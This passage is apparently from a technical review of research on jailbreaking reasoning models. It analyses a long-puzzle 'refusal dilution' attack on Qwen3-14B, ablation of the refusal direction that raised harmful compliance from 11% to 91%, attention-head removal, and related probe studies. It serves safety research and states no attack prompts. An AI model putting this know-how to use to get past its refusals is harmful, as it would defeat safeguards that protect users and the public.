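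*RAPO* (2026) measured more directly how much of the reasoning trace concerned safety. It split Qwen3-1.7B's traces into sentences, marked those about safety, and calculated their share of the tokens. This share was much higher in refusals than in responses where a jailbreak succeeded, and it fell as the attacks grew more complex.

This is consistent with refusal dilution, but a high share of safety reasoning could be a result of refusal rather than a cause, because a model that is about to refuse will naturally write about why. A stronger test would add harmless tokens to a trace while keeping its safety reasoning unchanged.

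### How early the outcome is predictable

All these studies assume that reasoning has some influence on whether the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found less influence than most people expected. The Princeton team tested four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones, and used a vote of four safety classifiers to decide whether each final answer was a refusal.

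They first tested how well the activation at the first token of the trace predicted the outcome. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to turn that activation into a refusal score. On examples the probe had not seen, its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a score ranks two groups. Take one response that turned out to be a refusal and one that turned out to be compliance, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the refusal has the higher score, with ties counted as half:

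AUROC = P(refusal score > compliance score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Suppose three refusals score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three compliant responses score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The refusal scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a refusal and a compliant response, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUROC does not involve a cut-off, so Ri and colleagues also chose one and measured the accuracy of the resulting predictions. The average of accuracy on refusals and accuracy on compliant responses was between 76% and 88%. A similar classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the prediction relies on information in the model's activations that a reader of the trace would not see.

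That information comes from the prompt. The team applied probes at 20 points along the prompt and found only a weak signal until near the end, where it rose sharply. By the time the model writes its first reasoning token, its activations already contain a good indication of what it will do.

Ri and colleagues also cut traces short to test whether the outcome was already settled, since a good prediction does not show that it is. They generated eight traces for each prompt, kept the first 20%, 40% and so on, and drew eight final answers from each partial trace. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of those answers that refuse. This is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 when they kept only the first 20% of the trace, and it fell further as they kept more.

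The paper concludes from this that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. The disagreement measure alone does not quite establish this, because disagreement would be zero at both points if a model refused eight times out of eight at the 20% point and complied eight times out of eight at the end.

Such reversals looked uncommon in their other tests. They compared 32 responses per prompt with reasoning on against 32 with it off, and the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Only 15% to 34% of reasoning traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and 71% to 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

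Reasoning still had some effect, but its direction varied by model. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, keeping more of the natural trace tended to raise compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B, it tended to lower compliance. When the team forced the models to reason past their natural stopping point, by blocking the token that ends the trace, behaviour changed little. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding of flat refusal rates, and makes the jump from 51% to 80% in s1-32B look more like an effect of the added instruction than of length.

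### The dip in the middle of the trace

Ri and colleagues also tracked how clearly a model's activations distinguish traces that end in refusal from traces that end in compliance. At each relative position in the trace, they calculated:

separation = squared distance between the two groups' average activations ÷ variance within the groups

The ratio is high when the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. In all four models, the ratio started high, dropped through the middle of the trace and rose again near the end. Five more models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

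This dip resembles refusal dilution, since the signal fades while the model reasons. But the recovery at the end shows that the model does not lose the distinction during a normal trace. The drop may also have a cause unrelated to refusal. In the middle of a trace, the final layer's activations largely reflect what the model is about to write next, which varies greatly between traces. That variation would increase the spread within each group and lower the ratio, even if the information about refusal were still present.

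### Can both findings be right?

The Princeton team found that the outcome is mostly predictable before reasoning begins, but this does not rule out that a long trace can weaken refusal, because none of the tests filled the trace with a long unrelated puzzle. The team did not set out to study jailbreak attacks, although 2,000 of its 2,500 harmful prompts were jailbreak-style requests from a collection called WildJailbreak. In the main comparison, compliance with harmful prompts ranged from about 27% for GPT-OSS-20B to 87% for Qwen3-8B. The early prediction therefore holds for adversarial prompts as well as plain ones.

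The order of the reasoning could matter a lot. In the forced-extension test, the extra tokens came after the model had finished its normal reasoning about the request, when its answer was probably settled. In the puzzle attack, the unrelated reasoning can come before the model has considered the request. The first 20% of such a trace may contain only the puzzle, so there is no reason to assume that it determines the outcome as firmly as the first 20% of a trace about the request.

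A reasoning trace can affect refusal even if it normally changes little. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, replacing a small model's original trace with one written under pressure to comply undid about half of its refusals. A model's own trace may usually continue in the direction its activations already favour, but a trace with very different content can redirect the model.

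Alternatively, the puzzle may weaken refusal before the reasoning trace begins. The early signal forms as the model finishes processing the prompt, so the attack's wording and layout could make the model likely to comply from the first reasoning token. The long trace would then be a side effect. This explanation would fit the 72% success rate on GPT-5-mini at minimal effort, and it would count against refusal dilution.

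Researchers could distinguish between these accounts by applying the Princeton probe to puzzle prompts at the first reasoning token and comparing its prediction with the model's final answer. If the probe predicted compliance, the prompt would be the likelier cause. If it predicted refusal but the model complied after a long trace, something during the reasoning must have changed the outcome, provided the probe still worked on prompts so unlike its training examples.

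A further test would check whether the separation between refusal and compliance still recovers at the end of a puzzle-filled trace. Zhao and colleagues measured a related refusal signal in Qwen3-14B with traces of 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but they did not measure that separation.

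## The refusal direction and how it fades

Zhao and colleagues tested whether long puzzle reasoning weakens the refusal signal inside a model, using a method from earlier work on chat models, which answer without writing a reasoning trace. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one pattern in the activations largely controls whether such models refuse.

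### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the tokens just after the request, which mark the end of the user's turn. For each layer and each of these tokens, they calculated:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This difference is the refusal direction. Averaging smooths out the details of individual requests, and subtracting removes what the two sets have in common. The result could still reflect differences in subject matter as well as refusal, so the team tested the candidate from every layer and position on 32 more requests of each kind. They kept the candidate that gave the most control over refusal with the least change to the model's other behaviour.

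The refusal component measures how far a particular activation extends along this direction. If h is the activation and v is r divided by its own length, then:

refusal component = h · v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Zhao and colleagues take h from the last token of the input.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (6, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 3), its length is 5, and v is (0.8, 0.6). A new request with the activation (5, 5) has a refusal component of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which is close to the average of 7.2 for harmful requests and far from the average of 2.2 for harmless ones. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.8, 0.6) from the activation and leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which has a refusal component of zero.

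Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added the direction to the activations at one layer, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

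Removing the refusal direction had less effect in some models. In Qwen 14B, an older relative of Qwen3-14B, removing it permanently raised the attack success rate on HarmBench requests from 9.5% to 84.3%. The same change to Llama 2-7B gave a rate of only 22.6% when the model ran with its default system prompt, which contained standing instructions that included safety guidelines. Without the system prompt, the rate was 79.9%. Further tests suggested that the wording of the guidelines did not fully explain the difference. Still, the result is an early sign that text in the context can help sustain refusal even after researchers have removed the direction.

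### Removing and adding the direction in Qwen3-14B

Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3-14B, comparing directions from different layers and token positions. Ablating the direction from layer 25 (of 40) at the fourth token from the end reduced refusal the most.

Removing this direction raised compliance with harmful JailbreakBench requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, cut compliance from 94% to 1%. Changes this large are hard to attribute to chance or an inaccurate judge. The direction can control refusal in this model, so measuring it makes sense.

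The two tests give less evidence about what a partial fall would do, because ablation removes the component entirely, whereas a long puzzle only lowers it. Zhao and colleagues describe the signal as "diluted below threshold", but removing the whole component cannot show where a threshold lies. Researchers could look for one by measuring how much the component falls during a long puzzle, subtracting the same amount while the model works on a short one, and checking whether the model starts to comply. They could also restore the lost amount during a long puzzle and check whether the model refuses again.

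Refusal may also be unusually easy to control in Qwen3-14B. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested ablation on four other open reasoning models, including the smaller Qwen3-8B. Ablation raised harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. Part of the gap from Qwen3-14B's 91% could come from scoring, since the study gave unfinished responses a zero. Ablation also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by a relative 5% to 30%, so the direction seems to affect other abilities too.

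### How much of refusal is in the trace?

The 91% figure has another ambiguity. Qwen3-14B presumably wrote both its reasoning trace and its answer with the direction removed. The ablation could have changed the answer directly or by changing the trace.

In the experiment introduced earlier, Yang and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They calculated one refusal direction at the end of the request and another at the end of the trace. To push the model towards compliance, they subtracted a multiple of one of these directions from its activations at a single layer. They then varied what happened to the trace.

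| Reasoning trace | Direction used for the push | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No push | 0% |
| Original | End of request | 39% |
| Original | End of trace | 43% |
| Removed | End of request | 70% |
| Rewritten during the push | End of request | 94% |
| Rewritten during an earlier push | No push | 48% |

The effect of the push varied by layer, and the 39% and 43% are the highest values the team found. The safety model that sorted the responses missed 16% of refusals and 12% of compliant answers in the hand-labelled sample. If those error rates held throughout, the true figures would be about 32% instead of 39%, 75% instead of 70%, and 44% instead of 48%, and the order of the conditions would stay the same.

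Changing the trace made a large difference to these rates. The difference should have been small if the refusal direction alone decided the outcome, so an explanation of refusal in this model has to include the content of the trace as well as the direction.

The 70% result is harder to interpret because the table doesn't show how the model behaved with the trace removed and no push applied. Removing the trace might by itself have made the model comply with some requests, or it might have made the model safer, as it did for s1-32B and DeepSeek's R1 models in the studies described earlier.

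The trace could still act through the refusal direction. If the original trace explains why a request is harmful, later tokens can attend to that explanation and rebuild the component that the push reduced. Yang and colleagues favour this kind of account. To test it, they could measure the component at the first token of the answer in each condition. If it was low whenever the model complied, the direction would be a last step that both the trace and the push can influence. If the model sometimes complied while the component was high, refusal would also have to depend on a second mechanism.

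Their experiment covers one small model, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found signs of the same dependence in four models, including the one Yang and colleagues studied. For each of 2,446 prompts, the researchers generated up to five traces and up to five answers from each trace. They scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1, then compared the variation in scores across all of a prompt's answers with the variation among answers that shared a trace.

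| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The prompt was identical each time, so every trace started from the same activations, and any difference in outcome must have arisen while the model was writing. The averages are small because the models responded to many prompts the same way every time, which fits the Princeton team's finding that the outcome is usually predictable early.

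For prompts where the outcome did depend on the trace, the first sentence sometimes determined it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The high-scoring sentence treated the request as something the model was trying to work out, while the other noted that someone was asking for it. Other openings followed this pattern less closely, and in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome emerged more gradually.

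These results suggest another way a puzzle could weaken refusal. A trace about a puzzle begins with problem-solving, and most of it contains no reasons to refuse. If a model relies partly on such reasons, it could become more likely to comply even if the puzzle left its refusal component unchanged. The two effects could also occur together.

### The trimmed-trace experiment

To test whether the refusal component falls as reasoning grows, Zhao and colleagues put the same puzzle prompt before every request and had Qwen3-14B write a puzzle-solving trace of 47,000 tokens. They cut tokens from the middle of this trace to make shorter versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. Then they ran the model on the prompt followed by each version and measured the component at the last token.

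They did this with harmless requests, direct harmful requests, and the same harmful requests wrapped in a stock jailbreak template. For every type of request, the component was close to zero in the first dozen or so layers and became pronounced after about layer 15. From there on, it fell as the trace got longer for both kinds of harmful request, most sharply in the late layers, but changed little for harmless requests.

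GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend more weakly, possibly because limited GPU memory restricted that test to traces of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens.

This design isolates length much better than the s1-32B pilot did. The request stays the same, and the short versions end with the same text as the full trace because the cut comes from the middle. The last few words are therefore unlikely to explain a difference between them. However, the cut leaves a gap in the argument, so a trace trimmed to 1,000 tokens is not quite like one that the model finished in 1,000 tokens.

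The steady readings for harmless requests are weaker evidence that the component is specific to safety than Zhao and colleagues take them to be. Suppose a long context shrinks every component by 40%, and the readings start at 10 for a harmful request and 0.5 for a harmless one. The first would fall to 6, which is easy to see on a graph, and the second to 0.3, which looks like no change. A general effect of long contexts could therefore produce the same results. Measuring directions unrelated to safety in the same way would show whether refusal fades more than other information.

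The experiment also does not show whether puzzle-solving matters. If 47,000 tokens of a novel lowered the component just as much, the cause would be distance from the request, and reasoning would matter only because it produces a lot of text.

In this experiment, every request followed the same puzzle, either in plain form or in the stock template, whereas the actual attack tailors the puzzle to each request. Using the same puzzle makes the comparison of lengths cleaner, but the refusal component may fall more or less in a real attack. The team also measured only the refusal component, not how often the model complied at each length. The fall between 31,000 and 47,000 tokens could therefore make the model much more likely to comply or make no difference to its answer.

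### Does the signal recover before the answer?

When the model gets a puzzle followed by a request, it normally reasons about the puzzle, then the request, and then answers. Zhao and colleagues trimmed their traces to stop at the end of the puzzle reasoning, so they measured the refusal component before the model had started to analyse the request.

A low reading at that point may be harmless, because the fall in Qwen3-14B could be the same temporary dip that the Princeton team found in ordinary traces. The two measurements differ, since more varied activations can lower the Princeton ratio without lowering an average component. But if the signal does weaken while a model processes other material, a longer puzzle might lower it further without preventing its return.

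Zhao and colleagues also compared the component between successful and failed jailbreaks at the last token of the complete response. By then the model has written either a refusal or a harmful answer, and its activations would reflect that text, so a low component there could result from complying rather than cause it. The most useful place to measure would be the first token of the answer, when the model has reasoned about the request but has not yet written its answer.

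Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, followed a refusal signal all the way to the end of the trace. They used a probe instead of the refusal direction. It takes an activation h and calculates:

refusal score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is close to 1 for refusals and close to 0 for ordinary answers. The team trained the probe on 256 examples, after which it was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace.

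In reasoning models with poor safety records, the score rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which close the trace and introduce the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. On the plateau before it, the scores were about as high as in models that refuse reliably. The drop was larger in deeper layers. When the team cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

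Yin and colleagues also found that reasoning can undermine refusal, but in a different pattern from refusal dilution. Their score stayed high throughout the reasoning and collapsed at the end, while in Zhao and colleagues' experiment the component was already lower by the end of the puzzle. The difference could arise because Yin and colleagues used no puzzles, so their models were presumably reasoning about the harmful request itself, which may have given the signal less opportunity to fade.

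The cliff is a doubtful explanation for the Qwen3-14B results. Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in the Qwen3 reasoning model they tested, and report that the score can rise at the end of the trace in well-aligned models. This agrees with the recovery the Princeton team saw in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. If Qwen3-14B behaves like these other Qwen3 models, its refusal signal would normally be strong again by the time it answers. Refusal dilution could then explain the attack on this model only if a long puzzle prevented that recovery.

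Yin and colleagues found that less reasoning led to more refusal, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the original trace helped to sustain refusal. Both teams studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they selected requests differently. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so their original traces had all led to refusal. Yin and colleagues did not restrict their requests to these, and the model complied with 32% of JailbreakBench requests in their tests. A trace that has led to refusal can therefore strengthen it, even though other traces lead the model to comply.

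### Recognising harm and refusing

Another problem is that the probe may have learned to detect harmful requests rather than refusals. In its training data, the refusals were responses to harmful requests and the ordinary answers were responses to harmless ones, so a probe that detected only whether the request was harmful would have scored just as well. The refusal direction has a similar weakness because it also comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. This matters because recognising harm and refusing appear to be partly separate inside the model.

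The evidence comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author is not the Zhao who wrote the puzzle paper. The team studied three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and compared activations at two places, the last token of the request and the last of the template tokens that follow it. The useful cases were those where a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

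At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. So the activations mainly reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, whether the model would refuse. Deleting the template tokens also lowered the models' refusal rates, from 100% to 85%, 96% to 59% and 98% to 81%.

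Zhao, Huang and colleagues then calculated a separate direction at each place and tested whether their effects differed. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged. The harmfulness direction therefore affected how the model judged the request, while the refusal direction mostly affected whether it replied negatively.

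In the same study, stock jailbreak templates and optimised strings of characters generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes led the model to represent the request as harmless. The refusal component could be low in either case, so the trimmed-trace experiment cannot show whether Qwen3-14B had stopped representing the request as harmful or still did so but was less likely to refuse.

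Another concern is that Zhao and colleagues took their refusal direction from near the end of the prompt but measured it at the last token of a puzzle trace, where the next word is likely to be about the puzzle. The 2025 study of harmfulness and refusal found that the meaning of the activations can change within a few template tokens, so a direction that controls refusal at the end of a prompt may measure it less reliably thousands of tokens later. One could check this by adding or removing the direction only from the last token of the trace onward and seeing whether refusal changes as much.

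Even at a fixed position, refusal may involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks the model cannot do. The directions differed, though those related to safety and content policy were more alike. Pushing a model along any of them had a similar effect on how often it refused, but ablating a direction left other refusal components in place. For harmful requests, one direction is probably a reasonable summary of the refusal signal, but a drop in the signal along that direction does not mean the whole signal has faded.

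A long reasoning trace cannot change what the model computed at the request, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the activations at the request marked it as harmful, that information is still available after 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning. The trace can only affect how much of that information reaches, through attention, the tokens where the answer begins.

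## Attention drawn away from the harmful request

Zhao and colleagues propose that a long puzzle trace weakens refusal by drawing attention away from the request. Their argument has four premises:

1. Tokens in the harmful request raise the refusal signal at the later tokens that attend to them.
2. Harmless tokens lower it.
3. As the reasoning trace grows, the request gets a smaller share of the attention.
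4. The signal eventually falls below the level the model needs in order to refuse.

The evidence for the first two premises comes from whole prompts. Harmful requests produce a larger refusal component than harmless ones. For harmless requests with no trace, the component in Qwen3-14B is positive in the middle layers and negative in the last ones. Neither result shows how much a single token contributes, and a typical puzzle token might contribute almost nothing. Researchers could check this by splitting an attention head's output, which is a weighted sum over tokens, into one part per token and projecting each part onto the refusal direction.

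The third premise is partly arithmetic. The fourth is untested, since ablating the refusal direction could not locate a threshold.

The argument also leaves out indirect routes by which information about the request can reach later tokens. The tokens just after a request already carry information about whether it is harmful, and a trace may mention the request again. Later tokens can attend to both, so the model could still refuse even if the request's own tokens lost most of the attention they received.

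### An invented example

Suppose a prompt has 500 puzzle tokens followed by 50 request tokens, and an attention head scores every token equally. Each request token contributes +60 to the refusal signal and every other token contributes −1. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. If s is the request's share of attention, then:

signal = 60s − (1 − s) = 61s − 1

| Reasoning tokens | Request's share of attention | Signal | Attention ratio |
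|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 ÷ 1,550 = 3.2% | +0.97 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 50 ÷ 3,050 = 1.6% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 50 ÷ 4,550 = 1.1% | −0.33 | 0.10 |

If the threshold is zero, the model refuses when the trace is shorter than 2,500 tokens and complies when it is longer. This result depends on the second premise. If the harmless tokens contributed nothing, the signal would fall from 1.94 to 0.66 but never turn negative, and the outcome would depend on the threshold.

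The last column shows the attention ratio, which Zhao and colleagues used to measure the effect:

attention ratio = attention on the request's tokens ÷ attention on the puzzle prompt's tokens

The reasoning tokens do not appear in this formula. When a head converts scores into weights, it divides every token's value by the same total, which cancels out of the ratio. A longer trace raises the total, so the request and the puzzle prompt lose attention in the same proportion. In a single head, this effect alone cannot lower the ratio, which falls only if the head starts to score the request lower relative to the puzzle.

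The team chose this ratio to remove the influence of length, so the ratio does not measure the request's share of all attention, which is the quantity in the third premise.

### The measured fall in Qwen3-14B

In Qwen3-14B, the ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 reasoning tokens to 0.158 with 4,000, a relative drop of 17%. The decline was clearest in layers 15 to 35 and largest at layers 28 and 30. The refusal component is also pronounced in these layers.

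A 17% drop is modest. In a single head, it would mean that the request's scores had fallen by about 0.18 relative to the puzzle's, because e^−0.18 is about 0.83. In the invented example, crowding cut the request's share of attention by two-thirds over the same lengths. If dilution does occur, length could account for more of it than any change in the scores, and the ratio would not measure the effect of length.

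At a ratio of 0.158 and with the prompt lengths in the example, each request token would still get about 1.6 times as much attention as each puzzle token, so the ratio does not mean that the model neglects the request.

Still, a selective shift, if real, would be interesting because it would suggest that the content of the reasoning matters: a model working on a puzzle attends more to the puzzle than to the request. Two less interesting explanations could also account for the drop in attention to the request.

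The first problem is how the team combined attention heads. Their formula has one weight per token, but every layer has many heads. Suppose one head puts 4% of its attention on the request and 10% on the puzzle, and another puts 1% and 10%. The combined ratio of request to puzzle attention is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. If a longer trace halves both of the first head's figures but doesn't change the second head's, because that head doesn't attend to the trace, the combined ratio falls to 3 ÷ 15, or 0.20, even though neither head's own ratio has changed. Calculating each head's ratio before averaging would avoid this problem.

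The other explanation is distance. In the puzzle attack, the request comes after the puzzle, so it is nearer to the reasoning. Suppose a token's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the end of the trace. In the invented prompt, the ratio would then fall from 0.125 with 1,000 reasoning tokens to 0.107 with 4,000, a drop of 15%, because being nearer makes less difference when both the request and the puzzle are far away. This calculation does not depend on the request being harmful. A good control would put a harmless question of the same length in the same position. If its ratio fell just as much, the shift would not be specific to harmful requests.

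The other weakness is that limited GPU memory restricted the attention measurements to traces of at most 4,000 tokens, whereas the team measured the refusal component up to 47,000. Most of the fall that the attention account is supposed to explain therefore has no matching attention data. Extending the trend to longer traces is not safe either, because a straight line through the two reported values would reach zero before 19,000 tokens, and attention weights are always positive. The curve must flatten at some point that the data do not show.

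Zhao and colleagues also mapped attention from the first tokens of the harmful answer in ten jailbreak samples. Most of it went to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. This bears more directly on the third premise than the ratio does, but a trace that makes up most of the context would receive most of the attention in almost any response. Connecting the pattern with refusal would require the same maps for requests that the model refused after an equally long trace.

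If long puzzles weakened refusal by reducing the model's attention to the whole request, they should also make its answers vague or off topic. The attack's high success rates suggest that the model still reads the request well enough to answer it, so dilution would have to affect the information that leads to refusal more than the information that leads to an answer. This is possible, since different attention heads may carry the two kinds of information, but it is a claim about specific heads rather than about attention as a whole.

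### Removing attention heads

Zhao and colleagues selected 60 attention heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell as the trace grew, removed them, and measured the refusal component. Without these heads, the component was about the same for harmful and harmless requests.

With a direct harmful request and a 1,000-token trace, removing selected attention heads lowered the component more than removing random heads did. Among the selected heads, removing those in layers 15 to 23 had more effect than removing those in the later layers.

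The paper describes the result as "sharply reducing refusals", but these comparisons measured the refusal component, not refusals themselves. Ablating the refusal direction showed that the two are related in this model. The team could count refusals to find out whether removing 60 heads has a similar effect on the answers.

The random heads are a weak control if they came from all over the network. The selected heads came from the layers where the refusal signal is strong, so removing almost any heads there might do more damage than removing heads elsewhere. A stricter control would use heads from the same layers that attend to the request just as much but whose ratio does not fall. If removing those heads lowered the component equally, the falling ratio would not explain why the selected heads matter.

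The difference between earlier and later layers is also easy to overinterpret. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so removing an early head can disturb everything after it. The attention ratio also changed most in layers 25 to 32, while removing heads had the most effect in layers 15 to 23, so the heads that contribute most to refusal may not be the ones whose attention changes most.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also supports the general idea that particular attention heads sustain refusal. It looked for heads that focus on the empty reasoning section when a model responds to a harmful request with its reasoning switched off. The most influential ones were in the lower layers, and intervening on them confirmed that they support refusal. But these heads attend to the empty section rather than the request. Reasoning about a puzzle fills that section with text, so it might interfere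 with refusal even if attention on the request stayed the same.

The ablations show that the selected heads help produce the refusal component, but not that the puzzle attack works through them. During an attack the heads are still present, and their attention shifts by a modest amount. The component might fall for some other reason, such as a change in what the heads read or in the layers after them.

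### The rescue experiment

To test whether the attack works through these heads, researchers would have to keep the long puzzle trace and undo only the change in attention. They could first run a harmful request with a puzzle trace short enough that the model refuses, and record the share of attention each selected head gives the request. Then they could run the same request with a trace long enough that the model complies, and raise the request's attention scores in those heads until its share matches the short run. If the change in attention causes the compliance, the refusal component should recover and the model should refuse again.

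The reverse test would reduce attention to the request in the short run to the level seen in the long one. If the model then complied, the loss of attention would be enough to explain the attack. Otherwise, something else about the long trace must contribute.

Both tests need controls. Restoring attention in an equal number of other heads should have little effect. Restoring it for harmless requests should not produce refusals, since an intervention that made the model refuse everything would also appear to restore its refusal of harmful requests. The researchers could match either the request's share of attention or the ratio of its attention to the puzzle's. Matching the share reverses crowding, while matching the ratio reverses only the selective shift, so doing both would show which effect mattered.

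*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used a similar technique to test whether the attention heads that detect harmful content feed the heads that push the model towards refusal. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads, but this did not rule out that both depended on something earlier. So the researchers swapped the detection heads' attention output between harmful and neutral prompts, holding everything else fixed.

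In five of six models, the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction fell when a harmful prompt received the neutral output and rose when a neutral prompt received the harmful output. Swaps in one direction explained 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between harmful and neutral prompts, and swaps in the other explained 39.4% to 70.6%. This is good evidence that the two groups of heads are linked, but a substantial part of the gap remained, so other routes probably matter too.

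For the puzzle attack, the swap would be between short and long traces. Swapping a head's whole output would not be quite specific enough, because the output depends on both the head's attention weights and the information at the positions it attends to. The attention account concerns only the weights, so the stricter test changes those and leaves the information unchanged.

Restoring attention in the heads that support refusal might also fail to rescue it, because other heads may actively suppress it. Yin and colleagues scored each head in isolation by how strongly its output pushed their probe towards refusal or compliance. For harmful prompts, some heads raised the refusal score and others lowered it. The researchers suspect that the score drops suddenly at the end of the trace because certain heads attend to earlier content that changes the model's behaviour.

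### Forgotten instructions after long reasoning

The attention account comes from research on ordinary instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks of reasoning models may succeed partly because models follow instructions less well after a long chain of thought, and they attribute this decline to attention dilution. They cite one May 2025 paper for the decline and another for its cause.

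The part of the argument about attention comes from *When Thinking Fails* by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025). They gave models instructions with checkable constraints, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, and compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the simpler of their two benchmarks, reasoning lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. Models sometimes concentrated on the content and neglected a simple constraint, or added a helpful remark that broke one.

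To look for a cause, the team measured the average attention on the constraint tokens while the model wrote its answer. It was usually lower after reasoning, but reasoning adds tokens to the context, which would by itself lower the average. Stronger evidence is that the drop was larger on average where reasoning had made the answer worse, especially in the early and middle layers. These results come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

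In the same paper, Li and colleagues compared the length of each trace with the change in accuracy and found almost no relation. The correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, was between −0.18 and 0.15 for every model on both benchmarks. Even at −0.18, length would account for only about 3% of the variation in that change. This result fits poorly with refusal dilution, because longer traces should have lowered accuracy more if attention dilution grew with length and caused the failures.

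But the test did not set the length of these traces, and its prompt told the models to think about the constraints. A trace that keeps returning to the instruction may offset the effect of its own length, which a puzzle trace would not do. The result is therefore stronger evidence against length as a general cause of forgotten instructions than against the puzzle attack in particular.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, did find an effect of length. Tingchen Fu, the first author, also co-wrote the puzzle paper, so the two papers are not independent. The team added constraints to 420 maths problems and tested 23 reasoning models on them. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems.

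The team sorted responses from three models by trace length and found that the models followed the constraints less often when their traces were longer. Difficulty could explain this, because harder problems need longer traces and models also followed constraints less often on the hardest ones. To avoid much of this confound, the team next used a fixed set of primary-school problems and forced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to keep reasoning on them. Compliance declined steadily as they increased the number of extensions from two to eight.

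They also tried something close to a rescue. After the model had finished its reasoning, they repeated the constraint before it wrote the answer.

| Model | All constraints met: original | All constraints met: repeated | Correct answers: original | Correct answers: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 21.7% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.8% |

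The large gain for Qwen3-32B fits the view that distance from the instruction was part of the problem. In a third model, repeating the instruction raised the average share of constraints met by less than one percentage point, and the share of correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Fu and colleagues offer diluted attention as a likely explanation but did not measure it. Repeating an instruction also emphasizes it, so repetition could help even if the model had never stopped attending to the original.

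In the maths experiments, the model carried out the main task but forgot a side condition. The puzzle attack differs because the model carries out the harmful request but fails to apply a rule from its training, which has no tokens in the prompt. If the model forgot the request, it would not give a harmful answer. The comparison with the maths experiments therefore works only if the model has to keep attending to the request to trigger the rule, which is the first premise of the dilution argument.

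### Attention during other jailbreaks

A closer parallel comes from Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, who measured attention on harmful requests while jailbreaks were taking effect. They used 100 AdvBench requests and four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. Their measure is called the attention rate:

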